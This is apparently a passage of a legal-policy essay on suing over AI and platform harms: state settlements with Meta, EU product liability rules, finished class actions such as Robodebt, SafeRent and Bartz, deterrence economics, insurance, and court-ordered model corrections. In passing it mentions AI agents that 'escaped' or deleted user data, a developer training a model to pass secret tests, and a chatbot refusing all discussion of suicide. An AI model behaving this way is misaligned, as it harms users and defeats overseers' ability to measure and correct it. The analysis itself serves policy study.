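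When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted violations by the number of brochures and other marketing materials. The state didn't have to prove what had happened to each patient. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million, at $1,250 for each of about 242,000 violations. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury assessed a $375 million penalty against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in a case about children and online predators, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. New Mexico's maximum is $5,000 per violation, so a penalty that size would require at least 75,000 violations.

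Theoretical maximum penalties can be implausibly high. In a suit by four states, Meta told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts told the Associated Press was unlikely, if not impossible. But because nobody knows how the judge will calculate the penalties, a company can't rule out a very large sum, which gives it a reason to settle.

### The Meta settlement

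Meta settled that case on August 26, 2026, eight days after the trial began. Dozens of states had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively, and of lying about the risks. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

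Meta owes $12.19 billion over ten years under the main agreement, and must pay the rest of the settlement only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) puts the guaranteed sum at about $12.7 billion, probably because that figure includes Texas. The guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, well under 1% of Meta's annual revenue.

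The changes to the product may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours, and give an independent auditor broad access to its records. The auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it.

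These terms suit a product that works the same way for everyone. Meta can change a default for all its teenage users at once, and the auditor can check whether it did. A similar agreement with OpenAI might set default limits for minors, but a rule that ChatGPT must not encourage delusions would be harder to audit. The auditor couldn't confirm compliance by checking a setting and would need to measure how often ChatGPT encourages delusions, and the agreement would have to say what rate is acceptable.

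### Politics, staff and money

An attorney general can also decide not to sue, and a successor may drop a case already filed. Voters elect the attorneys general of 43 states, and harm to children makes a better campaign issue than a hiring model's treatment of people over forty. Zweifel-Keegan points out that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, as are all 15 in a coalition that questioned OpenAI in August. California's attorney general is a Democrat, so concern about OpenAI isn't confined to one party.

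Government lawyers can also handle only a small share of the possible cases. In 2000, according to the *Waffle House* opinion, the EEOC received 79,896 complaints, found reasonable cause to believe 8,248 of them, and filed 291 lawsuits. States take on more cases by hiring private firms. Florida's co-counsel against OpenAI is Keller Postman, which under an earlier name represented the DoorDash couriers in their mass arbitration. Such firms often work for a share of what the state wins, which gives them a reason to prefer money to a change in the product.

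The people harmed may receive nothing. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion from Meta, or about $40 to $50 for each resident, but no resident will get a check. The proposed settlement earmarks the money for preventing or treating harm to young people from social media, and the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. States have a poor record of spending settlement money on the problem they sued over. Tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and the states spent most of what they received on things other than reducing smoking. A state can ask for restitution as well as penalties, as Florida and California do, but then someone has to identify the people owed money.

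Injured people can usually still sue for themselves. The Meta settlement does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

States have become more active against AI companies, but the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact claims, the kind of discrimination claim that best fits biased software. After President Trump's April 2025 order against using disparate impact, the EEOC asked to drop a case against the convenience-store chain Sheetz, whose criminal background checks had allegedly excluded Black, Native American and multiracial applicants at higher rates. It then gave its staff until the end of September to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December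 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

Applicants can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the case against Workday has continued. But they have lost the EEOC's help. The agency could have subpoenaed applicants' ages and scores from Workday's customers, which the plaintiffs spent a year failing to get, and could have sued for all the applicants without class certification. Its retreat could also weaken the law, because Judge Lin's ruling for the applicants on age claims relied partly on the EEOC's view, which the agency could now change.

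The effect is worse where only the government can sue. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court held that private parties cannot sue to enforce the disparate impact rules for recipients of federal money. If a university's admissions model disadvantages Black applicants without anyone intending it, they generally cannot use those rules, and the Justice Department no longer has them.

States can fill some of the gap. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which would help anyone who needs to rerun such a system. But the federal government has opposed state rules. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and that a judge barred the state from enforcing the law until the court ruled on xAI's request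 for an injunction.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers, individually or as a class, over defective designs and missing warnings. State attorneys general could sue too. The bill would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, a question OpenAI has raised in the injury suits. It would not change the rules on certifying a class, so each family would probably still have to prove its own loss. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin retires then, so another senator would have to revive it with Hawley.

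Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, if the developers publish certain information about how the models work. It hasn't passed either.

Proposals for Congress to override state law could do more to block these suits. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When the idea returned that fall, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws (Rinkerman 2026). Congress has not enacted a general override.

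The effect of any federal override of state law would depend heavily on its wording. The suits against OpenAI rely mostly on general laws against deception, which the White House proposal would largely leave to the states. But it would stop states from penalizing a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. That could remove the parts of Florida's case that concern mass shootings while leaving the parts about advertising.

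### Consumer groups in Europe

The European Union gives a similar role to consumer organizations. Under its Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, each member state approves nonprofit groups and public bodies that may sue on consumers' behalf. They can sue companies that break any of several dozen EU laws, including those on data protection, unfair commercial practices, product liability and AI. Arbitration clauses are less of an obstacle than in the United States, because EU rules on unfair contract terms make it hard for companies to bind consumers to arbitration before a dispute arises.

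A European consumer group that asks a court to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless, and no consumer has to sign up. This puts the group in nearly the same position as an American attorney general.

Compensation is harder to get. Each country decides whether its residents must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in other countries must always opt in. The Netherlands generally includes its own residents automatically, while Germany makes consumers register. If a faulty AI agent cost 10 million people €30 each, an opt-out case could recover €300 million. An opt-in case in which 1% of them registered could recover €3 million, which might not cover the experts' fees. The losing side normally pays the winner's costs, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so a small organization that sues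 takes a large risk for a limited reward.

### The new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a person's device or the company's servers. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much weaker in Europe. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied noncommercially.

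While a manufacturer controls a product through updates, it can be liable for a defect that an update introduces or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a product may change as it continues to learn. An update that substantially modifies an older system can bring it under the new rules, so the version matters in Europe as well. A claim over GPT-4o's behavior in 2025 would fall under the old law.

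The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. It removes the old law's €500 minimum for property damage, which helps groups of people with small losses. But it doesn't cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses, so a European version of the Workday discrimination case would need a different law.

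Its rules on evidence address many of the problems that American plaintiffs have had. Someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets, but the court can require the company to present the material in an understandable form. The court must presume that a product was defective if any of these is true:

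- the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. Even after the disclosure, a claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, for example because the technology is so complex. The court must then presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

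A household AI agent might delete family photographs after its owner asks it to free up space on a computer. If that counts as an obvious malfunction, the owner doesn't have to explain what went wrong inside the model, and lost data is what one would expect from such a defect. A consumer group could make the same argument for every owner whose photographs disappeared.

The presumptions would help less after a suicide. Even if the chatbot was defective, the court would have to decide whether suicide is a typical result of that defect, or at least whether the chatbot was a likely cause. The company could then use the person's medical history to rebut the presumption, so the evidence would still differ from one family to the next even though the burden of proof had shifted.

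A chatbot company may also argue that bad advice is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court decided a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A user can answer that the defect is in the software that produced the advice. This seems the better reading, since the directive expressly covers AI systems, but courts haven't decided the question.

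The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between a company's breach of duty and an AI system's output. It could have helped with some harms that the product rules leave out, including discrimination. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims of biased software therefore depend mainly on each country's own rules on fault and discrimination.

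### The first European cases

European groups have so far sued mostly over data and recommendation algorithms. In May 2025 a consumer organization from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a Cologne court to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused an urgent order because in its preliminary view Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts. The Austrian privacy group noyb had also threatened Meta with a group action over the training. It calculated that €500 for each of about 400 million European users would total €200 billion.

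In February 2025, SOMI, a Dutch foundation, went further and filed collective suits for damages in Berlin against TikTok and X. It accuses them of breaking EU data and platform laws, partly through the algorithms that choose what people see. German consumers must register for such cases, so the court can award money only to those who signed up, even if SOMI proves that an algorithm treated every user unlawfully in the same way.

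## Whether group lawsuits change how AI companies behave

A company that expects to pay for the harm its AI causes has a reason to prevent that harm. But a group lawsuit can fail at several stages, so even a company whose AI causes a lot of harm may expect to pay for very little of it.

### The expected cost of causing harm

A rough calculation multiplies the harm by the chance of getting through each stage and by the share of the harm that people recover at the end:

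expected payment = H × d × a × c × s,

where H is the harm, d the chance that people detect it and sue, a the chance that they escape arbitration, c the chance that a judge certifies them as a group, and s the share they recover. Suppose that a model does $100 million of harm, and that d is 0.5, a is 0.4, c is 0.5 and s is 0.3. The expected payment is then $3 million. These values are only illustrations, but none of them is extreme, and together they leave the company expecting to pay for 3% of the harm. If a safer model would cost $10 million more to build, the threat of a group lawsuit would not justify the expense.

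The calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity, separate injury suits and suits by state governments, so most companies face a threat larger than $3 million. It also assumes that a company can estimate the chances, which is hard with so few finished cases.

Uniform behavior raises c most directly. It should also raise d, because one researcher testing the model can find a fault that affects everybody. It may raise s a little if rerunning the model identifies the victims. It barely changes a unless every user saw the same badly designed sign-up page. If d rises to 0.7, c to 0.8 and s to 0.4, the expected payment triples to about $9 million. But even if detection and certification were certain, the original values of a and s would limit the expected payment to $12 million. A company trying to limit its exposure may therefore gain more from a well-drafted arbitration clause than from making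 its model less uniform.

Uniformity also makes liability all-or-nothing. A company sued over a thousand managers would win some cases and lose others, paying close to the average overall. A company with one model has, on the original figures, a 10% chance of paying $30 million and a 90% chance of paying nothing. The average is still $3 million, and a very large company can treat the two situations as equivalent. A start-up with $10 million can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is $1 million. Its founders may still fear a 10% chance of ruin more than one would expect from that figure, especially if they hope the company will be worth billions.

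When a company is unlikely to be caught, economists' standard answer is for the court to divide the harm by the chance that the company has to pay, as Polinsky and Shavell set out in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* in 1998. Here that chance is 10%, so the company would owe $1 billion when it lost. Of that, $30 million would be compensation and $970 million would be punitive damages, but the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

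### Four finished cases

Most group lawsuits over AI are still going on. The four in the table ended in court-approved settlements, though people have appealed the Anthropic settlement. Two of the four cases concern fairly simple government software.

| Case | Conduct | Payment | Time taken | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Government claimed welfare debts based on averaged income | A$112 million, then A$475 million plus costs | Filed 2019; approved 2021 and again in June 2026 | No recovery of invalid debts |
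| Michigan unemployment system | Software accused people of fraud without a human check | $20 million | Filed 2015; approved January 2024 | Agency announced its own reforms |
| SafeRent | Tenant scores allegedly disadvantaged people with housing vouchers | Up to $2.275 million | Filed May 2022; approved November 2024 | No scores for voucher holders for five years, unless independently validated |
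| Bartz v. Anthropic | Company downloaded pirated books | $1.5 billion | Filed August 2024; approved July 2026 | Destruction of the pirated copies |

Robodebt took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had truthfully reported no income and received benefits. The government then claimed the benefits back. Because it used the same faulty formula for everyone, a group could challenge the formula without examining each official's decision.

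In the first settlement, the government also agreed not to recover invalid debts from certain group members, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. But the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) reports that important evidence emerged only later, at a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify. The people who reopened the case argued that this evidence showed the first settlement had been unfair. The second settlement provides more than four times as much compensation. Services Australia expects to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones from mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s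 biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

The class action was at most part of the reason Robodebt ended. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, just as the class action began. That same month, it conceded in a separate individual suit by Deanna Amato that her debt was unlawful.

Michigan's system, MiDAS, cost $52 million. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions and that it had automatically imposed large penalties. The lawsuit covered conduct from October 2013 to August 2015 (State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023)). The $20 million settlement comes to about $6,250 for each of roughly 3,200 people, before legal fees. When the state announced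 the settlement, at least seven years after that conduct, its unemployment agency listed reforms that included upcoming changes to MiDAS (Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022)).

Neither case is a good test of whether lawsuits deter companies, because taxpayers fund the payments and the officials who chose the software seldom lose anything personally.

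SafeRent sells landlords a score that predicts how a tenant will behave. Two Black and Hispanic women with housing vouchers, which pay part of a tenant's rent from public funds, sued after landlords turned them down. SafeRent argued that the landlords made the final decision, much as Workday does about employers, but the judge refused to dismiss the main claims (ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*). Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), a landlord who wants a score from the company's "market" or "no-credit" model must certify that the applicant isn't using a voucher. Otherwise SafeRent provides background information without a score or a recommendation. It leaves the score out of all reports from its "affordable" model. The company can use a new score for voucher holders only if an outside organization has found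 it valid for them.

The lawsuit covered applicants in Massachusetts, but the agreement doesn't limit these changes to that state, so a small class may have changed a product for renters elsewhere. But SafeRent doesn't have to investigate whether a landlord's certification is true, and it may still pass on an ordinary credit score. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) certified the classes only for the settlement, so another group can't use the case as proof that claims over tenant scores are suitable for a class action.

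*Bartz* produced by far the largest payment, but the authors sued because Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies of their books, not because of anything a model did. The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes that the company said the pirated collections were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Some authors wanted Anthropic to delete its models or credit sources in the models' output, but the judge held that these requests went beyond the settlement. The authors kept their right to sue over what the models write.

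The settlement reached an unusually large share of the people it was meant for. Copyright registrations and book numbers identified the works, and by April 2026 claims covered 91.3% of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) contrasts this with estimates that participation in class settlements averages below 10%. No similar registry exists for people who received bad advice from a chatbot. The update also reports that several appeals, mostly about lawyers' fees, could delay the payments.

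It is uncertain whether *Bartz* will deter other AI companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, so the settlement cost less than 1% of the company's value. Anthropic had also begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the settlement leaves the industry without a precedent. Still, a rival deciding whether to download pirated books can now consider how much the settlement cost Anthropic.

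Of the defendants in these four cases, SafeRent accepted the most direct limit on how an algorithm may affect people, yet it paid only about 1/660 as much as Anthropic. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the size of a settlement is a poor measure of how much it changes an AI system.

### Research on deterrence

A better test of deterrence is whether companies behave differently when the threat of a lawsuit changes. *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (Justin Hopkins, 2018) examines a 1999 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states that made it harder for investors to bring class actions over misleading accounts. Companies in those states then misreported their finances more often than companies elsewhere, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had been deterring them.

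The evidence on employment is less encouraging. Michael Selmi found in *The Price of Discrimination* (2003) that class actions over discrimination had little effect on companies' share prices and that the settlements often brought little lasting reform. Kalev and Dobbin compared lawsuits with government reviews of employers' practices in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006) and found that reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects on who became a manager. They thought this was because reviews changed an employer's routines, while lawsuits only made discrimination more expensive.

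None of this research concerns AI. Investor suits may be especially likely to change company behavior, because a false statement reaches the whole market, the losses are large, and arbitration clauses seldom block the suit. A class action over what an AI company told its investors would be very similar. A class action over biased screening is more like the employment cases, where the research suggests that an audit may change behavior more than a payment does.

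### When the model or the money is gone

Lawsuits are slow compared with AI development, so a court order about a model may arrive after the developer has replaced it. *Bartz*, the fastest of the four cases, took 23 months from the complaint to final approval, while OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about 21 months. *Mobley v. Workday* will have been pending for four years when the judge considers certification in March 2027.

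Delay hurts a claim for money less, since a company can still pay for what an old model did, but it still weakens the threat. A company that could earn 10% a year on its money would need to set aside only about $18.6 million today to pay $30 million in five years. The managers who approved the model may also have left by then.

The company may also have run out of money. Character.AI, which had settled several families' suits over harm to teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Lawsuits probably weren't the main cause, although its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). According to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), computing alone cost the company about $7 million a month in 2026, while its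 revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

The winning bids for Character.AI's assets totaled just over $52 million, including $20 million from Disney for a license and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Even if the company had no other debts, that would cover fewer than nine awards the size of the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. Lenders with collateral usually get paid before people with injury claims.

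The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) told creditors that the company wanted to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. If the judge agrees, the new owner can run the same platform with the same models, and people with old claims can collect only from the sale proceeds. The new owner would still be liable for any harm the chatbots cause after the sale. Families may also be able to sue a richer company that was involved, as they did when they sued Google alongside Character.AI.

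### Insuring against one shared fault

Insurance could provide money for victims when an AI company has none. It works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It can expect about 100 claims, and in nearly every year there will be between 70 and 130, so $130 million is enough to pay them.

Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that the 1% is the yearly chance of a fault that affects all of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the losses are zero in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. An insurer with only $130 million in reserve would go bankrupt that year. Uniform behavior therefore makes faults harder to insure, although it also makes them easier to challenge in a group lawsuit.

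Insurers have begun to respond. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the US insurance industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could adopt from January 2026.

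An insurance exclusion for AI makes a rich company more careful, because it has to bear the loss itself. If the company is poor, its victims may go unpaid. Insurers can also improve safety by charging more for risky systems or requiring tests before covering them, and they lose that influence if they stop covering AI. They might be able to keep offering some coverage if they capped both each policy and the total losses from any one model, though victims would be protected only up to those caps.

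### Harm that nobody sues over

All of these difficulties arise after someone notices the harm. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a model scored other people, and a business may not realize that an agent altered one of its records. If the chance of detection in the first example were 2% instead of 50%, the expected payment would fall from $3 million to $120,000. A subtle fault can therefore cost a company less than an obvious one that does the same damage.

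Some harm also has no identifiable victims. If millions of people consult chatbots that make the same political mistake, a society may become worse at noticing the mistake, but no user has lost money that a court could award. A model that could help someone build a weapon is a serious danger before anyone is hurt, but people generally can't recover damages in federal court for a danger that never materialized. State governments can act in some of these cases, as California did over OpenAI's escaped agents.

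The largest harms would cost more than any company could pay. If a model caused $1 trillion of damage and its developer had $100 billion, the developer would face the threat of paying for at most a tenth of the damage, even if a lawsuit were certain to succeed.

### The danger of forcing settlements

The opposite worry is that class actions make companies pay too much. In 1973 the federal judge Henry Friendly called the results "blackmail settlements". The best-known example is *In the Matter of Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995), in which people with hemophilia sued drug companies whose blood products had infected them with HIV. The companies had won 12 of the first 13 trials. Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago estimated that if about 300 existing suits went ahead separately, the companies might lose 25 and pay $125 million. A class of 5,000 people could expose them to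 $25 billion in a single trial. Posner thought the companies would have to settle even if they were probably not liable, and the court threw out the class.

Anthropic had a similar problem in *Bartz*. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work in most cases, and less for some innocent infringements. For 482,460 works, that comes to about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review the class certification, and the request was still pending when the company agreed to settle.

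Only part of a settlement may be due to this pressure. Suppose a class has a weak claim with a 5% chance of winning $10 billion. The claim is worth $500 million on average, and the company would expect to pay about the same if everyone sued separately and one in twenty won. If it settles for $800 million to avoid the risk of ruin, certification adds only $300 million. Certification adds more when most people would never have sued separately. But if their claims are as likely to succeed as everyone else's, it is hard to see why the company should pay nothing for them.

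Courts also have ways to reduce the pressure. A judge can dismiss a meritless claim before deciding on certification, and since 1998 companies have been able to ask to appeal a certification order immediately. In *Sweetheart and Blackmail Settlements in Class Actions* (2000), Hay and Rosenberg suggested holding several trials on the shared question and averaging the results. If ten juries' verdicts were averaged, a company with a 5% chance of losing each trial would probably owe between nothing and a fifth of the full amount, rather than risking the full amount on one verdict. Each extra trial takes time and money, and American courts haven't adopted the idea as a regular practice.

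Liability can discourage useful products even when the claims are strong. A medical chatbot might give users $500 million worth of good advice and do $100 million of harm through bad advice, while earning its developer $50 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the product even though it does far more good than harm. Under a negligence rule, however, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the remaining mistakes. A developer that expects to pay for only 3% of the harm would also keep the product. This is less likely to hold for start-ups, which one large judgment could destroy, and it would no longer hold if courts removed the obstacles that keep payments low.

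### Orders that could correct a model for everyone

The most useful terms in a court order would be ones that someone can check, such as these:

- Withdraw the faulty version or restore an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.
- Change the system prompt or a default setting, and stop business customers from reversing the change.
- Stop producing a score or recommendation for people whom it treats unfairly, as SafeRent agreed to do.
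- Keep a specified kind of misbehavior below a stated rate on an independent evaluator's tests.
- Meet the same limit in every replacement model for several years.

A limit on the failure rate suits faults in the model's weights best. It lets the developer decide whether to retrain the model, filter its answers or do something else, so the judge doesn't have to design an AI system. The evaluator should keep the test questions secret, or the developer could train the model to pass them without fixing its behavior elsewhere. To verify a limit of 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 representative conversations without a failure. Covering replacement models matters as much as the limit itself, because an order about one version would have little effect once the company released the next.

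A federal injunction has to describe specifically what the company must do, so an order to "make the model safe" would be too vague. At least one person in the class must also face a real prospect of future harm, which is hard to show for someone who has stopped using the product. Companies can agree to more in a settlement than a judge might order after a trial. SafeRent accepted outside validation of its scores, and Meta accepted an independent auditor in its settlement with the states.

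A correction that reaches everyone can also do harm on the same scale. Suppose a court limits how often a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts, and the developer complies by making it refuse to discuss suicide at all. The chatbot would meet the limit, but users who had found the conversations helpful would all lose them at once. The order would also need to limit unhelpful refusals, and the evaluator would need to measure them.
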